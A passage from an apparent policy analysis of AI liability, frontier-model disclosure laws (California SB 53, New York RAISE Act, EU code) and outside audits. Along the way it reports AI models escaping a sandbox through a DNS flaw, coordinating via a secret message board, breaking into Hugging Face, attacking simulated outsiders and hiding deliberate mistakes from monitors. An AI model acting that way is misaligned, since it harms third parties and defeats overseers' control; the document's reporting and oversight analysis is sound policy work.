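Rejected job applicants get almost nothing from the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive to help people who sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Applicants therefore have to rely on ordinary discrimination law, which makes their claims depend on whatever records the employer kept.

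### The bills before Congress

Congress was considering three major bills on frontier models at the start of December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy, who argued that developers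 "ought to be able to show they've done their homework", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face is the obvious example. If the final text makes no exception for careful developers, thorough test records would help a company prevent incidents but would not protect it from liability for them. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem.

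Other proposals would change the value of test records in opposite directions. A Senate draft from September combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, a House Democrat published draft legislation to make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, meaning liable no matter how careful they were. It argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful reason to make models safe before release. As Ramakrishnan's example showed, that reason weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company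 owns.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, is the clearest example of a federal safe harbour. It would protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI, unless the developer was reckless or dishonest. In return, developers would have to publish information about their training data and evaluation methods.

The bargain is flawed because it would protect developers for disclosing their tests, whatever the results. A developer that published mediocre results would be as safe from lawsuits as one that published excellent ones. The bill relies on doctors to read the results and decide whether to trust the model. That is reasonable for a specialist choosing between two scanners, but a family doctor is not equipped to judge the evaluation methods of a frontier model. Patients would still have only the doctor left to sue.

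### Testing or paperwork

A law that protects companies for testing can lead them to test more, which is the usual argument for giving legal credit. The same law can also lead them to produce whatever document earns the protection, as critics usually object and as happened with the Nimrod's safety case.

Suppose the letting company expects $300,000 in legal costs from its software, of which $100,000 comes from a flaw that a proper test would find. Testing and the likely repairs would cost $160,000 on average, while an empty assessment costs $20,000. The state then passes a law that halves the legal costs of any company with an assessment. The table gives the company's total expected costs.

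| Choice | No credit | Credit for any assessment | Credit only for real testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assessment | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Empty assessment | $320,000 | $170,000 | $320,000 |
| Real testing and repairs | $360,000 | $260,000 | $260,000 |

Without credit, a company that cares only about money does nothing. Credit makes real testing cheaper than doing nothing, so the supporters are right that it changes the incentive. But if officials can't tell real testing from an empty assessment, the empty assessment is cheaper still, so the company chooses it and the flaw stays in the software. In this example, real testing becomes the cheapest choice only if officials refuse the credit to more than 60 per cent of empty assessments.

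Such a rate would have been hard to reach under Colorado's 2024 law. Companies had to hand over their assessments only if the attorney general demanded them, and the public couldn't compare one company's answers with another's. But the attorney general could write rules on what an assessment must contain, and could have required the numbers that make it testable.

But officials could check just one file in ten, chosen at random. For each, they would ask for the underlying records and repeat a single calculation, such as the share of low-scoring tenants who paid their rent. The letting company would still choose real testing if being caught with an empty assessment meant losing the credit and paying a fine of more than $750,000.

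## What developers must publish or report

A company usually keeps an impact assessment in its files until an official asks to see it. Developers of frontier models, however, must publish some of their safety evidence and send more of it to the state without being asked. California has required this since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. The laws treat the four possible audiences for this evidence very unequally.

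| Audience | What it gets | What it usually doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The developer's safety framework and a report on each released model | Full test results, or reports of particular incidents |
| Regulators | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use; in the EU, a detailed report on each model | In California, the full assessments behind the summaries |
| Business customers | In the EU, documentation of the model's abilities and limits | In California, anything beyond the public report |
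| Affected people | Notices from some deployers | Word from the developer that its model harmed them |

Business customers often have to test what they build, so they need information about the underlying model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to explain a model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. California has no such rule for frontier models, so an employer that wants to use one to sort job applications has to rely on the developer's public report or negotiate for more. That report will probably contain little about bias in hiring, because California's law mainly covers catastrophic risks.

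Most notices to affected people come from deployers. Colorado's new law will require these notices from January 2027, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems will require them from December 2027. California's frontier law doesn't require a developer to tell an organisation such as Hugging Face that a model has broken into its systems, although other laws, such as data breach laws, may.

### California's SB 53

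AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most of the duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition would not cover a chatbot that encouraged 60 people to harm themselves in 60 separate conversations.

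A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection against theft, and the risks of using its models internally. The state doesn't judge whether the approach is good. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of the final bill, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". But the developer must follow the framework it publishes. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, including one that weakens a commitment, with its reasons, within 30 days.

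A developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller companies, the report is little more than a product description, with the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their framework. A system card that contains all this information counts as a transparency report. The statute doesn't define "summary", so a paragraph might be enough, though OpenAI published a long document on Astra.

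SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report only when it gives outsiders a model for something other than developing or evaluating it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so the law didn't require a public report on the tests that led to the cancellation. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments for models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public, according to the committee's analysis, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential.

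### Which incidents count

Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
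- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Summaries of the law can make this list sound broader than it is. In August, Fortune (2026) described a duty to report unauthorised access or loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages". Under the statute, property damage alone must be reported only if it is part of a catastrophe that causes more than $1 billion in damage.

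The difference matters for the break-in at Hugging Face in July and the escape through a DNS flaw in September. Nobody was physically hurt in either, so OpenAI would have had to report them only if its models had deceived the company in the way the statute describes. Lawyers could disagree about whether agents using a package service as a secret message board were deceiving their developer or exploiting a badly built sandbox. A reporting system meant to give early warning should not depend on that argument. OpenAI disclosed both incidents publicly anyway, and Fortune reported that in August the company asked California to go beyond reporting duties.

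The public won't see the individual reports. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, combined account each year of the incidents it has reviewed. A reader might learn that there were six incidents but not whether one company was responsible for all of them.

Staff responsible for managing critical safety risks can also tell the attorney general about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and the company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees with these protections could reveal a misleading summary that outsiders would have no reason to question.

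### Redactions and penalties

A developer may, without anyone's approval, black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, which may be why published figures differ. The penalty clause doesn't cover developers with less than $500 million in revenue, although they must also report incidents.

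A $1 million fine is less than one day's average revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and delaying a release by a week could easily cost more. The fine alone is therefore a weak reason to finish an assessment, though a public finding that a company broke its safety promises could do much more damage.

### New York and the EU

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53. The amended act borrows much of California's wording, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to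 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The remaining differences mostly make New York stricter. Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, and a new state office can write rules that require further reports. The office must also approve any alternative schedule for the internal-risk summaries, while in California the developer only has to notify the state. Large developers must register and pay for the office's work.

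New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. Suppose a company has good grounds on 1 March to think that its model escaped control and injured someone, but confirms this only on 20 March. Its report would be due in New York by 4 March. In California, the company might argue that it didn't "discover" the incident until 20 March and had until 4 April to report it.

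The act's registration portal opened on 10 November, and Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Legislators are already considering a successor that would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors (StateScoop, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026).

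The EU asks for a much fuller document. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. For a model with systemic risk, the developer gives the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, normally before release, and the public gets at most a summary. The report must describe the model, how the developer identified and analysed the risks, the test results and the safeguards. It must also justify the decision to go ahead and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For each relevant test, it must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and the model's responses.

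This is closer to a safety case than anything California requires, because the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The random examples are also a good idea. If a model "failed" a hacking test because the software crashed, a reader might discover that from five transcripts but not from a percentage.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement begins | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
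| Detailed model report to the regulator | No | No, unless the new office requires one | Yes, under the code |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU date is when the Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models. Their duties had started a year earlier, but those with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The fines are for breaking the Act, since the code is not law.

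### OpenAI's attempt to satisfy both

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU code. OpenAI also still uses its older Preparedness Framework, under which it classified Astra as Critical. The table matches some legal requirements with OpenAI's commitments.

| Legal requirement | OpenAI's commitment |
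|---|---|
| Define thresholds for dangerous abilities (California) | Three risk tiers for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control; its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory |
| Describe the use of outside assessors (California) | OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts |
| Report on each released model (California and EU) | A Safety and Security Model Report, with details also in system cards or other reports at launch |
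| Explain material changes within 30 days (California) | A published log of changes with the reasons |
| Justify accepting the remaining risk (EU) | A written justification, including when it might no longer hold |
| Keep the model report current (EU) | A decision every six months on whether to update it for the most capable models |

Some of OpenAI's commitments are much easier to break than others. Anyone can check whether a change appeared within 30 days, but OpenAI can't break a commitment that says it "may" consult outside experts, even if it consults none. Astra's system card shows that OpenAI does use outside testers, which is more than the framework commits it to.

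The document also assigns legal responsibility for compliance in California to OpenAI OpCo LLC and in the EU to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk there.

### The missing risk tiers

On 14 September, eleven days after Astra's release, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. The new framework covers four kinds of risk and sets out tiers for three of them, but OpenAI had not published any of these tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September. Midas was most concerned about loss of control, which is not a category in the Preparedness Framework.

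OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

The framework's wording leaves OpenAI some discretion. In it, OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory except where they concern AI improving itself, and never expressly promises to publish a tier for every model. Astra's system card also contains many results relevant to loss of control, even if OpenAI didn't label them that way.

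Midas still has the better argument on loss of control. OpenAI's framework lists loss of control among the risks whose severity and probability the company currently estimates. If OpenAI made that estimate for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and its result. If OpenAI didn't make the estimate, it needs to explain why the framework allowed it to skip that step for a model it considered Critical in cybersecurity.

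A published loss-of-control tier for Astra would have been useful. OpenAI's middle tier covers models that perform about as well as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read their reasoning. In an OpenAI experiment, a monitor caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate mistakes when the company told the model to hide them. One experiment doesn't prove that Astra belongs in the middle tier, but readers would reasonably want to know whether OpenAI thought it did.

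Midas had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune reported that OpenAI called the wording of its Preparedness Framework "ambiguous". OpenAI maintained that the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. It had tried to clarify this in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI may well have always intended this interpretation, but a promise does very little to restrain a company that can decide what the ambiguous wording means on the day it releases a model.

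### How a promise becomes a standard

Before SB 53, a developer's safety policy was mostly voluntary. Now a large developer that departs from its framework breaks the law, even if nobody is hurt and even if the framework required more than due care would. Midas founder Tyler Johnston told Fortune that "it's totally up to [developers] to choose what the rules are". The statute excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not failures to follow the framework.

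If Midas were right about all three releases, California could seek up to $3 million, assuming each deficient report counted as one violation. New York could seek up to $7 million for the same conduct after its law takes effect.

The framework can also matter in a negligence case. American courts generally let juries consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of what precautions were practicable, but don't treat those rules as the legal standard of care, because that would make a company better off having no rules. A developer that publicly promised to test for loss of control would struggle to persuade a jury that such a test was unheard of or too expensive. Following the framework doesn't guarantee that the developer will win, because SB 53 leaves all other legal duties in place. In its findings, the legislature wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

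A plaintiff might go further and cite the violation itself as evidence of negligence. It is unclear whether that would work when the company wrote the rule it broke. Published statements can also expose a company to claims that it misled consumers or investors, and those claims don't depend on SB 53.

SB 53 gives lawyers a reason to keep developers' promises vague. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for 30 days but releases its latest after 25. Another promises "appropriate testing" and spends three days on it. The first developer has violated SB 53 and the second probably hasn't, although the first tested for much longer.

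New York's requirement of detail should reduce this problem if the new office enforces it. California could also explain how detailed a framework must be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, lists the level of detail among the early choices that will shape the law for years. The report supports California's approach of letting developers design their own safety practices while officials verify their claims, but says the state still needs stronger means of evaluation. California currently relies on developers' claims much more than it verifies them.

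### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, models and effects on users. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happened after release.

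Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, because the researchers added harder questions and companies they had not scored before. The index also gives points for disclosure regardless of the results disclosed, so a company could earn a point by admitting that it skipped a test. IBM's score shows that a large company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM's models are not at the frontier and it probably has less to lose from revealing how it builds them.

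In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 AI Safety Index, expert reviewers graded seven companies. The institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. One reviewer complained that even when companies published tests, they rarely explained how the results related to the risks. The grades are partly a matter of opinion, and the institute campaigns for stricter rules, but anyone can check whether a company published a test.

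Both studies cover the period before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they describe what companies disclosed voluntarily. The law should raise the lowest scores on safety testing, since a large developer can no longer release a frontier model and publish nothing about catastrophic risk. It will do less to raise scores on the other subjects in the Stanford index, such as training data, which SB 53 doesn't mention.

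### Detail and secrecy

Suppose two developers each report that their model "blocked 98 per cent of harmful requests". The first tried every request once. The second let its testers reword each request up to ten times and counted a failure if any version worked. If the tries were independent, the first model would let through

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 per cent

of requests under the second developer's conditions. The second model would let through only about 0.2 per cent under the first's. The headline figures are identical, but one model is roughly ten times easier to misuse per try. Rewordings of one request aren't really independent, so the true gap could be smaller, but nobody could even suspect it without knowing the number of tries.

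Developers have good reasons to withhold some details and poor reasons to withhold others.

| Detail | What readers could do with it | Danger of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, number of tries, testers' time and access | Compare results and recognise a weak test | Small |
| The test questions | Judge whether the test measures the right thing | Later models may learn the answers in training |
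| Attacks that worked | Check that the developer has fixed the problem | Criminals could copy them |
| Training methods | Understand why the model behaves as it does | Competitors could copy them |

Developers can safely publish most of what an outsider needs to recognise a weak test. For example, OpenAI disclosed how much computing power went into part of its search for jailbreaks in Astra, and how little time Apollo had for its work. Such facts affect how much a reader should trust the results but don't help an attacker, so a developer can't plausibly cite security as a reason to leave them out.

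Even with these details, readers may not be able to compare companies, because each one designs its own tests. In its review of an OpenAI policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology objected that comparable transparency reports depend on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. That is a good reason to develop common methods, but developers can already report how they ran their own tests.

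Successful attacks are harder to handle. A developer can fix the weakness first and publish the details later, as software companies often do. That works less well for a jailbreak that exploits something common to most language models, because there may be no complete fix. A regulator could receive the details in confidence, as the AI Office can in Europe. California requires a developer to keep the unredacted text but doesn't require it to send that text to the state, and no official is routinely responsible for comparing it with the published version. Unless an independent evaluator has seen the original, the public has to trust the developer's description of what it removed.

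## Independent audits and outside evaluators

The words "audit" and "evaluation" cover several kinds of outside check, which support very different claims about care. At the hospital with the X-ray software, one auditor could confirm that the staff have a procedure for testing new software. Another could open the test file and count 392 correct results out of 400. A third could run the software on the same images and get 392 again. All three would report no problems, but the safety argument would still be wrong because the images came from a different make of scanner than the hospital's. Finding that error requires someone to check whether the test supports the safety claim.

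| What the outsider checks | Access needed | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a process exists | Policies, interviews and a sample of records | The company had a system for managing risk |
| Whether the documents are accurate | Original logs and the staff who made them | The company did the work it describes and reported it honestly |
| Whether a repeated test gives the same result | The model, the test questions and the settings | The results are reliable |
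| Whether the safety argument holds | All of the above, plus internal models, unredacted reasoning and freedom to look for contrary evidence | The decision was reasonable on the evidence |

Some disputes need only a limited audit. If a plaintiff alleges that a company invented its test results, an auditor can settle the point by comparing the report with the logs, without judging whether the system is safe.

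### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks and the effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification firm reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow what the documents say. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check each year.

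The organisation itself decides how much risk to accept and which parts of its business the certificate covers. The certificate therefore belongs mainly in the first row of the table and slightly in the second. It is good evidence against an allegation that a company had no system for managing AI risk, but it provides very little information about any particular model.

Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Nobody had certified the configuration of its hacking tests, so the later break-ins during those tests don't necessarily mean the certificate was wrong.

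### California's two audit laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One of them, SB 813, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an AI auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organisation". The agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of AI systems, employ enough experts and stay free of the assessed company's control. The company may pay its assessor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an assessor, for reasons such as misleading reports or lapses in cybersecurity.

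The scheme is voluntary, so no company has to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit before releasing a model. The version that legislators debated in July would have created a commission to write safety standards for AI systems. The enacted law instead directs the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

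SB 813 gives audits some legal weight. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that someone performed an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is much weaker than the presumption of reasonable care in the early draft. It probably changes little, since most judges would consider a serious audit relevant anyway, but it stops a company from arguing that an audit is conclusive. The clause has no effect until the agency identifies a standard. It also refers only to the performance of an audit, so a company could cite one that it failed, though the plaintiff would presumably then ask to see the report.

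AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which requires the agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This would seem to include a check on whether OpenAI follows its published framework, as SB 53 requires, but probably not a red team's search for jailbreaks.

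Registered auditors may not:

- audit a company if they have a financial or other interest likely to impair their objectivity, although ordinary fees are allowed
- audit their own work
- assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the company's employee in the past 12 months
- let individual auditors seek or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way.

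An earlier version of the law would have banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law allows an auditor to accept one the day after signing the report. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe the results, suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, and disclose any material gaps in what the auditor could see. The report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or attach legal consequences to a good or bad result. But auditors must keep their reports for ten years, so a company that commissions an audit also creates a dated list of weaknesses that a court might later read.

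The California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version "premature" because the field lacked objective standards, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against defined expectations, but she welcomed the laws as a first step. The Chamber has a point, since auditors can register without an exam and a buyer will learn only what methods they claim to use. But the registry will also collect reports of misconduct, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. New York has no register of the people who audit hiring tools.

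### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and reacts to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing only the model.

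In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was working with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

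| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | An agreed topic for each organisation |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team | Some internal models and training processes; no internal Slack |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Restricted largely to people OpenAI has approved |
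| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |

Six METR staff work at Anthropic. Anthropic can redact material including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Without such a statement, readers can't tell a harmless redaction from one that changes the conclusion. METR took a similar approach earlier in the year, when it assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March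 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

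The restrictions on conversations are the most worrying part. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee who thinks a manager has hidden a bad result may well keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

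In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. Even a narrow review can be very useful, since Anthropic's audits had missed how badly misaligned Mythos 5 was, and Transluce is looking for that kind of failure in OpenAI's tests. However, a good report from Transluce would support only OpenAI's claim that it tests alignment carefully, and would not show that the company contains its models securely or acts on its monitors' alerts.

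### What one outside review disputed

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and concluded that it did not adequately support the claim.

METR thought the survey had too few participants and overly coarse answer options, and that the framing of its questions made the results hard to trust. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. More fundamentally, the argument did not account for the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research long before fully automating it.

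METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports since the release of the model automating a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

Months of uneventful use after a release can make people more confident that a model is safe, but they can't show that the developer took due care, which depends on whether it had good enough evidence when it released the model. Anthropic may have had better evidence than it put in the report, in which case the report understates the care it took.

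METR published two reviews in May, one of Anthropic's original report and one written in the expectation that Anthropic would revise the public text. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists confidential material METR had from a previous review, including five passages missing from a public report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This kind of access lets outsiders find mistakes such as the missing answer, which readers of a published summary would be unlikely to notice.

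### Government testers

Britain's AISI tests frontier models before release with the companies' cooperation. The developer doesn't pay it, and it can publish unwelcome results. For example, AISI found Astra attacking simulated outsiders. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that AISI and its American counterpart had tested OpenAI's models, and that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. But an institute that relies on cooperation has little leverage if a company offers it only a few days of testing or a limited version of the model.

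In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to a licensing system in practice.

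The public knows little about what the government tests. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that officials would not disclose details of the framework. This secrecy makes the framework poor evidence of due care. A developer could tell a court that the government had examined its model and raised no objection, but without seeing the tests and results, a jury couldn't tell whether officials had looked for the problem that caused the harm.

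### Time, expertise and standards

Short deadlines limit what even a very good tester can find. METR complained in 2025 that it had relatively little time with o3 and another OpenAI model, and warned that testing before release was not a sufficient strategy by itself, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Apollo had three days for Astra. Suppose a team has a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw on each working day. Its chance of finding the flaw within n days is

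1 − 0.95^n,

which is about 14 per cent for three days, 79 per cent for six weeks and 98 per cent for four months. In this example, a clean report after three days is almost worthless as evidence that the flaw doesn't exist.

Qualified evaluators are scarce. METR alone works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. If its methods miss a risk, two leading developers may miss it too. The EU's code of practice excuses a developer from independent testing if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The science is also young, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about its methods and the field's independence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter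 alongside access.

There is no agreed standard for a frontier model to pass. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, but an evaluator of a frontier model has to choose both the tests and the acceptable level of risk. Two competent evaluators could therefore examine the same model and disagree without either making a mistake. For now, a report that explains the evaluator's reasoning is much more useful to a court than a certificate that the model passed.

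### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic does not pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Individuals, charities and government bodies, including AISI, fund METR. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm that it also chose as an embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion each in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

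Conflicts of interest reduce the value of a clean report even if the auditor is competent. Suppose one safety file in five has a serious flaw, and an auditor finds 70 per cent of such flaws without raising false alarms. After a clean report, the chance of a serious flaw falls from 20 per cent to

0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7 per cent.

If the auditor doesn't report about half the flaws it finds, to avoid losing the client, the chance falls only to about 14 per cent, yet a reader would see the same clean report in both cases.

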